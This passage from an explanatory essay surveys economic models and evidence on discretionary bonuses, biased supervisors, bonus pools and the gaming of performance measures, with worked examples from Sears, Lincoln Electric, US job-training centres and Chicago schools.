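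At v = 19/6 the profit from the measure alone reaches zero. If the measure is any worse, a firm that has lost its workers' trust does best to shut down, so its fallback profit is zero however bad the measure becomes. Within this range, improving the measure raises profit only while the firm keeps its promises, so the firm has more to lose by breaking them and can promise a larger unwritten bonus, b. In this sense, a better measure and the unwritten bonus are complements. The effect on the written bonus, β, is ambiguous in general, because a better measure justifies a larger β but a larger b reduces the need for it.

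The effect of the worker's outside opportunity, w, depends on what the firm would do after cheating on the unwritten bonus. If it would carry on with the measured bonus alone, it has to match w whether or not it cheats, so w doesn't affect the unwritten bonus. If it would shut down, a higher w makes the relationship less profitable but leaves the fallback unchanged, so the firm can't promise as large a bonus.

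The complementarity has little effect in the table, where b rises only from 0.71 at v = 10 to 0.74 at v = 19/6, but it matters far more to a slightly less patient firm. At a discount rate of 9%, no unwritten bonus is believable by itself, and the written bonus alone loses money when v exceeds 19/6. Yet the firm can employ the worker profitably for v up to about 10.3 by using both. At v = 5, for instance, a written bonus of 0.08 adds just enough profit to make an unwritten bonus of 0.54 believable, and the firm earns about $49 a period.

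### The general limit on discretionary pay

Among other assumptions about pay, Baker and colleagues ruled out negative bonuses, so only the firm was ever tempted to break the agreement. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) covered the general case, in which the limit applies to the difference between the most and the least discretionary pay the worker can receive.

To see why, let the agreement call for a bonus after good work and a payment from the worker to the firm after bad work. The firm will pay the bonus only if it is no larger than the value of the firm's own future gains from the relationship. The worker will hand over money only up to the value of his. Adding the two conditions gives

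highest discretionary payment − lowest ≤ (joint gain per period from the relationship)/r

The joint gain is what the two earn together beyond what they would earn after falling out. How they divide it doesn't affect the limit, because a party with more to lose can bear more of the temptation. In the example with v = 2, the joint gain is $45 a period and the limit is again $560. The limit doesn't stop a firm from paying a generous salary, but the firm can't credibly make much of anyone's pay depend on its opinion unless the relationship is valuable.

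The worker also has to know roughly how valuable the relationship is. Halac (2012) starts from the same limit and studies what happens when the parties have incomplete information about that value. In the earlier example, this seems to be a serious problem. Without a measure, a worker should believe a promise of 0.69 from a firm with a discount rate of 8% but no promise at all from a firm with a rate of 9%, and he might find it hard to tell the two firms apart.

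The threat behind all these promises is also open to question. If the firm cheats, it and the worker give up unwritten bonuses forever, even though both could gain by resuming them. If they expect to resume them, the firm loses less by cheating, and its promise becomes harder to believe. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this objection but set it aside, partly because game theorists had not agreed on how to handle it. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen, 2020) later put renegotiation at the centre of a model in which a court-enforced contract applies only until the parties agree on a new one.

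### Distorted judgement, and judgement as a correction

So far the firm has judged success perfectly. Baker and colleagues also sketch a version in which a supervisor's verdict is distorted in the same way as the measure. The verdict is favourable with probability εa, where ε averages 1 and has variance u. The worker knows ε before he acts, so he can work harder when the supervisor is likely to be impressed and less hard otherwise. The main results still hold. As u rises, the firm relies less on the unwritten bonus and more on the written one.

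With two distorted signals, even a firm that workers trust completely should use both. If the two distortions are independent, the best bonuses are

b = v/(u + v + uv) and β = u/(u + v + uv)

With u = 1 and v = 2, b is 0.4 and β is 0.2, and the two bonuses together yield 60% of the first-best surplus. The verdict alone would yield 50% and the measure alone 33%. The supervisor is not usually easily impressed on the same days that the target is easy to meet, so using both bonuses evens out the worker's effort. This version still assumes that both sides see the verdict and that the supervisor reports it honestly, whereas a supervisor who keeps it private can favour some workers over others.

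A firm can also use its judgement to correct the measure. Suppose the manager learns μ after the results are in. A mechanic who met his target on an easy day should get less for it than one who met it on a hard day. Baker and colleagues call this a subjective weight on an objective measure. The firm pays a written bonus of β for meeting the target and adds a discretionary amount, b(μ), that depends on what the manager has learned. To get first-best effort every day, the total has to be

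β + b(μ) = 1/μ

Suppose μ is 1/2 on half of all days and 3/2 on the other half, so that v = 1/4. The total bonus should then be 2 on hard days and 2/3 on easy ones. If all of it is discretionary, the firm is most tempted not to pay on a hard day, when it owes 2. With γ = 3, it will pay only if its discount rate is about 0.8% or less. If it puts 2/3 in a written contract, it can withhold at most 4/3, and it will keep its promise at discount rates up to 1.25%.

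A firm with a rate of 2% can't reach the first best. It should raise the written bonus to about 0.75 and promise another 0.53 on hard days, which is too little. The written bonus is then slightly too high for easy days, but it raises the reward on hard days, when the worker would otherwise do too little. At rates of 2.5% or more, the firm can't credibly promise any correction. The measure in this example is fairly good, so a firm that lost its workers' trust would still do reasonably well with the written bonus alone.

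Contracts of this kind look vague from outside. Everyone knows how the firm measures performance, but the contract doesn't state how much a good result will earn. In the model, the worker knows what he will get on each kind of day, and only a court does not.

### The companies behind the model

Sears was one of three firms that Baker and colleagues used to illustrate the effects of distorted measures. The food company H.J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. Dun & Bradstreet, which sold credit reports, paid its salespeople no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 it faced lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had tricked customers into larger subscriptions by overstating their past usage.

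Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2022), in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, added two later examples. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, Washington Mutual rewarded mortgage brokers for writing subprime loans to virtually anyone who applied. At the bank Wells Fargo, aggressive sales goals had led staff to create two million fake customer accounts by late 2016.

All five firms show the damage from a distorted measure, but they provide no evidence about unwritten bonuses, so Baker and colleagues turned to firms that combined measures with judgement. Investment banks could have paid corporate-finance staff on the fees they generated, but most instead spent considerable resources assessing deal quality, customer satisfaction and the training of junior colleagues. Even traders, whose results a bank can measure every day, received a significant part of their pay as a discretionary bonus.

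Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, is the most detailed example. Its workers had no base salary. About half their pay came from piece rates, a fixed amount for each item produced, and the rest from a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, quality, output, and ideas and cooperation. They earned about twice the average for manufacturing employees, and their productivity was more than twice the industry average. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, point out that managers and workers both considered the bonus fair, although no manual could define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. They argue that such shared understandings are often hard to build. The 1994 model avoids this difficulty by assuming that both sides can recognise a success.

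Lincoln's bonuses came to about half the company's profits before tax and bonuses, or roughly twice its net income after tax, so it had much to gain by withholding them. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rates helped to make workers productive, which made the relationship valuable enough for the company to keep its promise to pay the bonuses. Output also counted towards the bonus, although the piece rates already rewarded it. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a subjective weight on output that let supervisors allow for the conditions a worker had faced.

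The argument about piece rates is plausible, but it depends on Lincoln having been unable to make a profit from piece rates alone, which the paper does not establish. In the model, better piece rates support a larger bonus only under that condition. If Lincoln could have made a profit that way, the model predicts that better piece rates would have shrunk the bonus. Since the theory allows for either result, the case can't test it without some estimate of how Lincoln would have fared after losing its workers' trust.

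The example of O.M. Scott, a former division of the conglomerate ITT, has a similar problem. Investors bought the company with borrowed money and replaced its small, almost constant bonuses with ones that varied much more. For top managers, half of the bonus depended on corporate financial results and half on personal goals that a superior assessed. For division managers, individual goals counted for only a quarter. Baker and colleagues suggest that better financial measures made the larger judgement-based bonus possible. But the company's owner, debts and objectives had all changed at once, so the better measures may not have been the reason.

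As its prospects worsened in the early 1990s, IBM abandoned its longstanding, unwritten promise of lifetime employment. It pushed staff towards early retirement while trying to appear to honour the promise, and many of them did not believe it. IBM also began to assess its business units on figures such as revenue and profit rather than at its discretion. This fits the prediction that a firm with a less valuable future will rely more on explicit contracts, although a company in trouble might want closer financial control for other reasons.

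Baker and colleagues present these cases as qualitative observations consistent with their models. The cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, since nobody measured v, r or the profit each firm would have made after breaking its word. One of the firms, Bennett, Strang and Farris, is a composite law firm that the consultant David Maister invented for teaching. While it was small, its three founders divided the profits at their own discretion and could generally persuade an unhappy partner that they had good reasons. As it grew, an elected committee took over and began to consult data such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee refused to publish weights for these figures because it feared that partners would try to raise their scores instead of doing what was best for the firm. By the end of the case, partners were demanding a more objective system and doubted that the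 committee knew enough about their work to judge it.

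## 1988 to 2016: what goes wrong when a supervisor judges

A well-informed committee might still have judged the partners in Maister's law firm badly. The 1994 model mostly assumes that the firm observes success perfectly and lies only to save money. Other economists studied what happens when workers can influence the supervisor who judges them, when the supervisor has favourites or her own priorities, and when she and the worker honestly disagree about the work.

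### Working on the evaluator

Influence activities are efforts to sway the evaluator instead of doing the work. Paul Milgrom analysed them in a 1988 paper, *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*. According to Prendergast and Topel's summary of the paper in *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), subordinates waste productive time lobbying for the outcomes they want. For example, a mechanic might spend Friday afternoon telling his manager how hard his week was rather than repairing cars.

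In Baker's model, lobbying distorts a rating in the same way that needless repairs distort a profit figure. If a unit of lobbying and a unit of repair work each raise the rating by one, the best rate is again 1/2, and the joint gain is half what it would be if the manager ignored lobbying. The firm can make pay less sensitive to ratings, or give extra weight to facts that lobbying can't change, such as seniority.

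A worker can also please his boss by agreeing with her, which distorts the information she hired him to find. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. In the basic model, as described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. She has a rough estimate and employs a worker to make a better one. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, she can check his effort only by comparing his estimate with hers, so she pays him for coming close to her own. He then has a reason to find out what she thinks.

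Suppose the boss's and the worker's estimates have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and neither person knows anything else about the answer. If the worker reports his estimate honestly, the boss can average the two and cut her error variance from 1 to 1/2. But suppose he has picked up a hint of her opinion, with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. To come as close as possible to her estimate, he should put a weight of 2/3 on the hint and 1/3 on his own estimate. She can allow for her own opinion when she reads his report, but she can't remove the error in his hint, so her error variance falls only to 5/6. If he knows her estimate exactly, he repeats it and she learns nothing.

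Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to lead to more centralised decisions. The theory also implies that a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have bosses too, who may take a subordinate's disagreement as a sign that the manager is a fool. That explanation is a guess, but the objection is a good one, because the boss in Prendergast's model would make sacrifices to avoid the conformity that many real bosses seem to invite.

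### Favourites

Prendergast and Topel's supervisor cares about the worker's pay as well as her own. She values each extra dollar he earns at h dollars to herself, where h is positive for a favourite and negative for someone she dislikes. The firm pays him at a rate α on her rating. Head office also has its own reading of his work, perhaps an output count or a senior manager's impression, and fines her if her rating departs from it. If a bias of x costs her kx²/2 in expected fines, one more unit of bias brings her hα and costs her kx, so she chooses

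bias = hα/k

The supervisor distorts her ratings more when more of the worker's pay depends on them, whereas ordinary noise stays the same size. If the firm doubles α, the weight of the rating in pay, noise adds four times as much variance to the worker's pay. Favouritism adds sixteen times as much, because every bias also doubles. A risk-averse worker has to be paid more to accept the extra risk. Firms also use ratings to assign jobs, so larger biases put more people in the wrong ones.

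Firms can reduce the damage by giving a supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy deserves, which Prendergast and Topel call bureaucracy. They mention the economics department of a major American university, which grants tenure to junior staff who have published six refereed articles, one of them in a top-five journal, and gives little weight to what senior colleagues think of the research. When a supervisor judges, the weight given to an opinion changes the opinion itself. Holmström's informativeness principle assumes that it doesn't, so under that principle the department's rule would be a mistake, since the colleagues presumably know something that a count of articles doesn't show.

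In this model, a predictable bias does little harm because the firm can allow for it. Bias does more harm when the firm doesn't know which supervisors are biased or by how much. Prendergast and Topel therefore expect firms to rely more on objective measures for groups about whom supervisors' attitudes vary more. They cite Claudia Goldin's finding that women work in occupations that rely more on such measures, which is consistent with their prediction but could have other causes.

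Their oddest result is that favouritism can save the firm more than it costs. Supervisors enjoy having power over people and will accept lower salaries to get it. The firm should choose the worker's incentives as though favouritism didn't exist if it sets the fine optimally, the supervisor is indifferent to risk and ratings don't affect job placement. The saving on the supervisor's salary then more than covers the extra pay the worker needs for putting up with her. The result can fail if the supervisor dislikes risk, or if the firm also needs the fine to make her observe the work carefully. It also leaves out the worker's colleagues. *Favoritism in the Federal Workplace* finds that US federal employees who perceive more favouritism trust their organisations and coworkers less and are less willing to speak up, though it's unclear from the association which came first.

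### Lenient and compressed ratings

Ratings are lenient when supervisors score people too high on average, and compressed when the scores differ less than the work does. Many firms try to keep supervisors honest by calibrating ratings, or checking each supervisor's scores against someone else's view. Prendergast and Topel show that this can cause compression, because a supervisor who expects such a check tries to guess what the other person will report.

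Suppose workers' talent varies as much as the supervisor's errors in observing it. She sees a mechanic perform 10 points above what she expected. On average, half of that difference is talent, which head office will also notice, and the other half is her own error. Her best guess is that head office will rate him 5 points above expectation, so she rates him 5 points above too. For the same reason, she rates a poor performer higher than she observed. If all workers were equally talented, she would give everyone the expected score, whatever she observed.

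The firm can restore the worker's incentive by doubling the amount that pay changes with the rating. But that also doubles the supervisor's temptation to favour people, so calibration has a drawback even if the second opinion costs the firm nothing.

Leniency is easy to explain when a supervisor likes her staff and somebody else pays the bonus, but harder to explain when she pays it herself. Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025) study the second case in *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias*. Their supervisor dislikes submitting a rating that differs from what she believes about the worker's effort, which pulls ratings towards the expected score, but each point also costs her money. If she chooses the rating after seeing the work, she marks people down on average. She is lenient only if she can commit to a way of rating before the work starts.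 The worker enjoys an inflated score, so promising one makes the job more attractive to him.

### Making a bad rating cost the firm something

A boss who pays the bonus herself can save money by denying that the work was good. Baker and colleagues relied on the value of future dealings to restrain her. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, looked for a contract that would work in a single encounter, even when the boss and the worker have different private views of the work.

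Suppose a Sears mechanic's month goes well nine times in ten if he is careful and five times in ten if he isn't, and being careful costs him $40. A $100 bonus for a good rating is just enough to make care worthwhile, because care raises his chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points. But only Sears sees how the month went, so if the two dealt with each other only once, Sears would rate him badly whatever happened and keep the $100.

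The promise becomes believable if a bad rating also costs Sears $100, for example because Sears has agreed to give the money to charity. Sears then spends $100 either way, so it gains nothing by lying. But one month in ten goes badly even when the mechanic is careful, so on average Sears and the mechanic together lose $10 a month to the charity. Lang (2023) credits James Malcomson and Lorne Carmichael with noticing in the 1980s that subjective evaluation needs payments to a third party.

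Few firms have such a clause, although *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information* (Bester and Münster, 2013) mentions baseball teams that can fine players but must give the fines to charity. MacLeod meant the lost money to stand for things like prolonged conflict or a valued worker quitting. Suppose the mechanic starts a dispute only when he gets a bad rating for work he thought was good. If he and the manager always agree, the threat of a dispute that would cost Sears $100 is enough to keep the company honest, and no dispute ever happens.

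Now suppose they sometimes disagree. When the manager thinks the month was good, the mechanic agrees 90% of the time. When the manager thinks it was bad, he still thinks it was good 30% of the time. Sears can now get away with some lies, so a dispute has to cost it $111 to deter them (100/0.9). Disputes also break out after honest ratings, and the average loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × $111, or $3.33 a month. In general,

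average loss = chance of a bad month × bonus × ρ

where ρ is the mechanic's chance of thinking well of the month when the manager doesn't, divided by his chance when she does. Here ρ is 1/3. It is zero if they always agree and 1 if their views are unrelated, in which case the loss is $10 again.

Because the loss grows with the bonus, disagreement makes smaller bonuses better. To see this, let the mechanic choose how careful to be. His chance of a good month is 1/2 + a, care costs him 3a², and a good month is worth 1 to Sears. A bonus of b leads him to choose a = b/6. Value less the costs of care and conflict is highest at

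b = (1 − 3ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)

as long as ρ is below 1/3. Beyond that, the best bonus is zero. The table again assumes that success is worth $1,000.

| Disagreement ρ | Best bonus | Chance of a good month | Joint gain from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 67% | $83 |
| 0.1 | $875 | 65% | $51 |
| 0.2 | $667 | 61% | $22 |
| 0.25 | $500 | 58% | $10 |
| 1/3 or more | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The pay gap between well-rated and badly rated mechanics narrows as the mechanics' views diverge from the manager's. MacLeod shows more generally that subjective evaluation compresses pay compared with a verifiable measure. If there are more than two grades and workers' views are unrelated to the firm's, the firm should pay everyone the same except those with the worst grade. That grade is the strongest evidence of carelessness, so docking pay only for that grade gives the most incentive for the money lost. A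 related result in *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (Castro-Pires, 2023) is that when a manager rates a worker on the firm's behalf, no scale can do better than one with two grades.

MacLeod also uses the model to question how economists often measure discrimination, by comparing the pay of people who perform equally well. In the model, discrimination lowers a worker's performance as well as his pay, so controlling for performance may understate the discrimination.

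In these examples the mechanic's opinion affects what Sears pays out but never what he receives, so he gains nothing by misstating it. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, find that this arrangement is best for a risk-averse worker when the firm's information is relatively more precise than his. But MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, show that the worker's account does affect his pay when he has to give it first. They think this makes contracts for experts such as physicians and financial advisers much harder to design.

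### Keeping the worker in the dark

William Fuchs extended MacLeod's approach to longer relationships in 2007. He concluded that the firm should not give the worker feedback along the way, according to Zábojník's *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback* (2010).

The charity example shows why. With monthly ratings, Sears and the mechanic lose $20 on average over two months. Suppose that Sears instead sets aside $1,000, waits two months, and gives the money to charity only if both months were bad. A careful mechanic has a 1% chance of losing it. If he is careless in one of the two months, the chance rises to 5%, which costs him $40 on average, so he is just willing to be careful in both. The average loss is now 1% of $1,000, or $10, half of what it was. (Sears can lower his salary to make up for the larger bonus.)

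The scheme works only if the mechanic doesn't know how the first month went. If he learned that it went well, he would know the $1,000 was safe and stop being careful. Over three months the average loss would still be only $10, but Sears would have to put $10,000 at stake. Few mechanics would want so much of their pay to depend on a secret assessment.

Zábojník objects that firms evaluate people partly to tell them how they are doing. He cites a survey in which 53% of respondents listed feedback among the three main purposes of appraisals, and 69% listed setting pay. In his model, feedback makes honest ratings possible. A worker's effort achieves more when he is more able, and he learns about his ability from the rating. The firm is tempted to rate him too low to save money and too high to make him work harder next period, and a well-designed contract makes these temptations cancel out. The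 contract also needs a verifiable measure with at least some value, because otherwise the ratings can be truthful but provide no incentive. Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger doubt the premise that a boss knows a worker's ability better than the worker does. That premise seems more plausible for a new recruit than for a mechanic with twenty years' experience.

### A supervisor with her own priorities

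The supervisor may also want different work than the firm does. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) gives the example of a retail chain whose salesman should divide his effort between selling and giving good service. Head office sees only his sales. The store manager sees more, but she is active in the local community and cares too much about the shop's reputation for service. The salesman therefore puts too little effort into service if he is paid on sales, and too little into selling if he is paid on her opinion.

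In their model, the chain values the two kinds of effort equally. The sales figure gives service a weight of φ and selling a weight of 1 − φ, and the manager's own preferences give them weights of η and 1 − η. The manager finds out what the salesman did with probability p. The sales figure is reliable with probability q, and otherwise he can make it show whatever he likes. If the first best is worth 1 to the chain, the best contracts that use only one source yield

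sales figure alone: q / 2(φ² + (1 − φ)²)

manager alone: p / 2(η² + (1 − η)²)

The formulas are identical, so a biased supervisor distorts effort just as a distorted measure does. When the source is perfectly reliable, each is the squared cosine from Baker's geometry. If the sales figure puts 80% of its weight on selling, the manager puts 80% of hers on service, and p and q are both 0.8, either source alone yields 0.59.

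The chain could instead pay a bonus only if the salesman hits a sales target exactly and the manager approves. She can't push him towards service so far that he misses the target, and he can't hit it by selling alone, because she would probably notice and refuse. The chain gets balanced effort and a payoff of 0.96. Some of the improvement comes from having two chances to catch a shirker, and the rest from the opposite biases of the target and the manager.

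Combining the measure with the manager's judgment helps less when both are biased in the same direction. If the sales figure puts 80% of its weight on selling and the manager puts 90% of hers there, the best the chain can do is hold the manager to the sales figure's mix, for a payoff of 0.71. Feltham and Xie showed that with two verifiable measures, the chain could correct the bias by giving the worse one a negative weight. This doesn't work with a manager, because if a good rating lowered the salesman's pay, she would threaten him with good ratings to get the work she wants.

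Opposite biases don't guarantee balanced effort either. If the manager rarely sees what the salesman does, he ignores her and hits the target the easiest way he can. In the example with opposite biases, this becomes a problem when p falls below about 0.22. If the figure is too easy to fake, she ignores the target instead. The model assumes she and the salesman can't make enforceable side deals. If they could, and she cared only a little about the work, she might sell him good ratings.

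### Fixed pools and extra evaluators

A bonus pool gives the firm no reason to underrate its workers, and it wastes no money. If Sears commits to paying two mechanics a total of $200 and the manager decides only how to divide it, a bad rating for one moves money to the other and saves Sears nothing. In 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns set up a pool of up to $165 million for five executives. The pool's size depended on the bank's return on equity, and no executive could receive more than 30% of it.

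A pool's weakness is that the mechanics compete only with each other, so they can both be careless and still split the $200 equally. In a one-off job, each would be tempted to work a little harder than the other. *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) shows that people who work together for a long time can agree not to compete. They both shirk if each one's effort makes the other's more productive, and take turns working if one can stand in for the other. Pools therefore suit short relationships and largely separate tasks, while unwritten promises to individuals work better for long relationships and closely connected tasks. Moving people between teams can help a pool because they spend less time with the same colleagues without leaving the firm sooner.

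Baldenius and Glover find that when success takes two people, a firm can do better with a bonus pool of fixed size than with one that grows when the team does well. If the pool depends on the team's success, one person who works alone hardly raises the chance of a payout, so the firm must pay a lot to tempt either of them to break an agreement to shirk.

Forced distributions, which require a manager to give fixed shares of the staff each grade, also hold the wage bill constant. General Electric's "vitality curve" is an example. Zábojník points out that they work well in a large workforce, where the required distribution can be close to the true one. In a team of two, an excellent mechanic can get the low grade, or a poor one the high grade, depending on who his colleague is, so mechanics don't learn much about their own ability. Zábojník nevertheless favours a forced distribution for a small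 group if the verifiable measure is poor, because incentives then matter more than informing workers about their ability. Neither a pool nor a forced ranking prevents favouritism, since the supervisor still decides who gets the larger share.

Averaging the ratings of four supervisors cuts the error variance to a quarter if their errors are independent. It doesn't reduce errors they share, such as a common prejudice or being misled by the same performance. The firm may also reward supervisors for agreeing, as a check on their effort, but this gives each of them a reason to guess what the others will write. In the working-paper version of *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) listed the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly.

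Another possibility is to make the supervisor an owner, because she then bears the cost of discouraging good workers. But she also pays their bonuses, so she can still save money by marking them down. Prendergast and Topel add that concern for reputation can also bias ratings. For example, a supervisor who fears looking racist may inflate the rating of a minority worker who has done badly.

### Using a public measure to check the rating

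Bester and Münster (2016) combine a private judgement with a less accurate public measure in a single interaction. The worker's wage can't be negative. The firm can commit to firing him in certain circumstances, but it loses part of what he has produced if it fires him.

In their numerical example, output is either 10 or 6. The worker chooses e, the probability of high output, at a cost of 5e²/2. Only the firm sees output, but a public signal about it is right three times in four. If firing the worker before he finishes loses a quarter of the output, the best contract pays him 1.875 after a good rating and nothing after a bad one. It also requires the firm to fire him if it rates him badly and the public signal then turns out good.

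If output is really 10 and the firm denies it, the signal will contradict the firm three times in four, and the firm will then have to fire the worker and lose 2.5. The expected loss is 1.875, which equals the wage it would save by lying. If output is really 6, an honest bad rating leads to firing only one time in four, at a cost of 1.5, so the expected loss is 0.375. A payment to charity would have to be 2.5 to deter the same lie, and it would cost an honest firm an expected 0.625. Firing is the cheaper guarantee because it costs the firm more when the worker has done well, which may be why dismissals are much more common than payments to third parties. If firing loses very little output, however, the firm needs both firing and a third-party payment.

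This contract earns the firm about 0.56 more than it would get from a worker who makes no effort. A bonus based on the public signal alone would earn it only 0.11 more. Bester and Münster prove that when the wage can't be negative, the best contract always uses the private rating. Without that limit, a risk-neutral worker could pay a penalty after a bad signal, and the public signal alone would be enough to achieve the first best.

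When the firm rates the worker before the signal arrives, his wage need not depend on the signal, which is used to check the firm. If the firm rates him afterwards, his wage must depend on both the rating and the signal, but the firm's profit is the same.

A more accurate signal always raises the firm's profit in this model, but in the 1994 model a better measure could destroy an unwritten promise by giving the firm an alternative to keeping it. The results differ because a court enforces the firing clause in this model. But when a misleading signal contradicts an honest bad rating, the firm would gain by ignoring the clause, and the worker, whose wage is zero anyway, would lose nothing. If both expected to ignore it, the firm could lie again.

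## 1995 to 2014: gaming and discretion observed at work

Most of the early evidence that agents game distorted measures consisted of stories, such as the company cases in the 1994 paper. Gaming is hard to measure because agents usually hide it and outsiders rarely know how much an action adds to value. For example, a job-training centre that enrols the applicants most likely to find work may be gaming its employment rate, but it is choosing well if those applicants also gain the most from training. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that evidence that centres prefer job-ready applicants doesn't by itself show that the centres are doing anything wrong.

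Researchers therefore looked for behaviour that only the reward rule could explain. Bonuses often depend on deadlines and thresholds that have little to do with the value of the work. In 1998 Paul Oyer compared companies that were otherwise similar but ended their financial years in different months. Sales varied more at the end of the financial year, when firms work out salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle. The finding doesn't show whether salespeople were only changing the dates on their reports or also working at different times. If they changed only the dates, a firm that understood this could discount the figures and lose little.

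### Job training and the life of a measure

The US government's job-training programme for poor people provides the most detailed evidence. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centres decided whom to admit and how to train them. The Department of Labor gave modest budget increases to centres that did well on its performance measures. The programme's value is the amount by which training raises people's earnings over their working lives. Measuring it would have required knowing what they would have earned without training. An experiment that estimated this at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department instead used cheaper measures, chiefly the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Each centre's target allowed for the local economy and some characteristics of its trainees.

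Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace how the department revised its measures as centres learned to game them. The gaming began under an earlier programme, before any money depended on the results. Centres could choose when to close a case, and they kept some people on their books for two or three years after their last contact. Under the 1982 law, the department therefore made centres close the case of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

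If a trainee had a job when her training ended, her centre typically closed her case at once, before she could lose the job. Otherwise, it waited until she found one or the 90 days ran out. According to Heckman and colleagues, this timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

Waiting isn't necessarily gaming, since a centre might spend the time helping a trainee look for work. Centres' behaviour at the end of the year is harder to explain innocently. The employment rate was calculated afresh each year, and a centre received an award if it beat its target. Because centres delayed closing cases, they usually reached the end of the year with some jobless people whose training had finished, and they could count these people in that year or the next. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has closed 100 cases, and has 20 jobless people whose cases are still open.

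| People with jobs among the 100 closed cases | Jobless cases to close this year | Final employment rate | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50% | No |
| 70 | 9 | 64.2% | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | 66.7% | Yes |

The centre with 60 successes has already missed its target, so it loses nothing by closing all 20 cases and starting the next year without them. The centre with 80 can close them all and still get its award. The centre with 70 should close only nine and keep the other 11 open until the next year.

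Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, used records from the experiment to test for this pattern. They found that centres closed jobless cases sooner when they were far above or well below their targets. A trainee's needs don't depend on how close her centre is to its target, so it is difficult to see this as a training strategy.

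They also asked whether the timing was just bookkeeping or took resources away from training, and concluded that it did harm. Training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated dates the most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, at the end of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the June results, because a badly run centre might both manipulate dates and train people poorly. However, people who train in June may differ from those who train at other times.

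In 1990 the department replaced its measures with ones based on the three months after a centre closed a case, including weeks worked and earnings. It also dropped a measure of cost per successful placement. Each centre had a fixed budget and could lower this cost only by placing more people, so the measure gave centres a second reason to favour quick placements over long courses. The department said the cost measure had discouraged longer training. Firms that sold classroom training had also lobbied against the measure.

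Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 centres by telephone in 1994 to find out how they had responded. Of the 11 who answered the relevant question, nine said their staff now kept track of people until the three months were over. One centre called each person in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered help to anyone who had lost a job. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to be patient. All this help stopped after the thirteenth week. Some of it may have led to lasting jobs, but the cutoff suggests that centres timed it for the measurement date.

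Under a new law, in 2000 the department also extended the follow-up period to six months, surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction, and began to compare people's earnings before and after training. This comparison gives centres less reason to pick people who would have earned well anyway. But people often enrol just after their earnings fall, and those earnings tend to recover even if the training is useless. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, found that centres might still be choosing whom to help based on the need to meet targets.

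Courty and Marschke interpret this history as trial and error, in which the department introduced a measure, discovered how centres gamed it, and revised it. They concede that politics, lobbying or chance could also explain the changes, but they found no evidence for these explanations in the revisions they studied. If they are right, the department could not have avoided the problem by choosing its measures more carefully at the start, because local staff knew more than the department did about how to influence the measures.

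Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They compare the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after rewards depend on the measure. If the correlation falls, they infer that agents are gaming the measure. Data from a public organisation fitted that prediction. The test requires an independent estimate of the true goal, which few organisations have.

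Gaming doesn't always do much harm. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes that moved in stages from partly to fully performance-based contracts. Providers selected clients who were easier to place in jobs and gamed their contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programmes' results. Full performance pay seems to have increased the number of more employable people who found jobs, but not how long the jobs lasted.

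### Altered answers in Chicago

In Chicago the agents were teachers and school administrators, and some of them cheated. From 1996 the school district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If the school didn't improve enough, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. The district also began holding back pupils in certain grades who failed to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics.

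In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms had cheated, using pupils' answers to every question on the district's tests from 1993 to 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each room once per year. They looked for classes that showed two signs of cheating at once.

One sign is a large rise in scores that doesn't last. If a teacher changes her pupils' answers, they haven't learned anything, so they should do badly the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

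fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. One that ranks 0.95 and then 0.50, as might happen with a very good teacher, scores 1.15. A class that ranks 0.50 both years scores 0.50.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for such unlikely blocks, for classes whose answers were unusually similar overall or on particular questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

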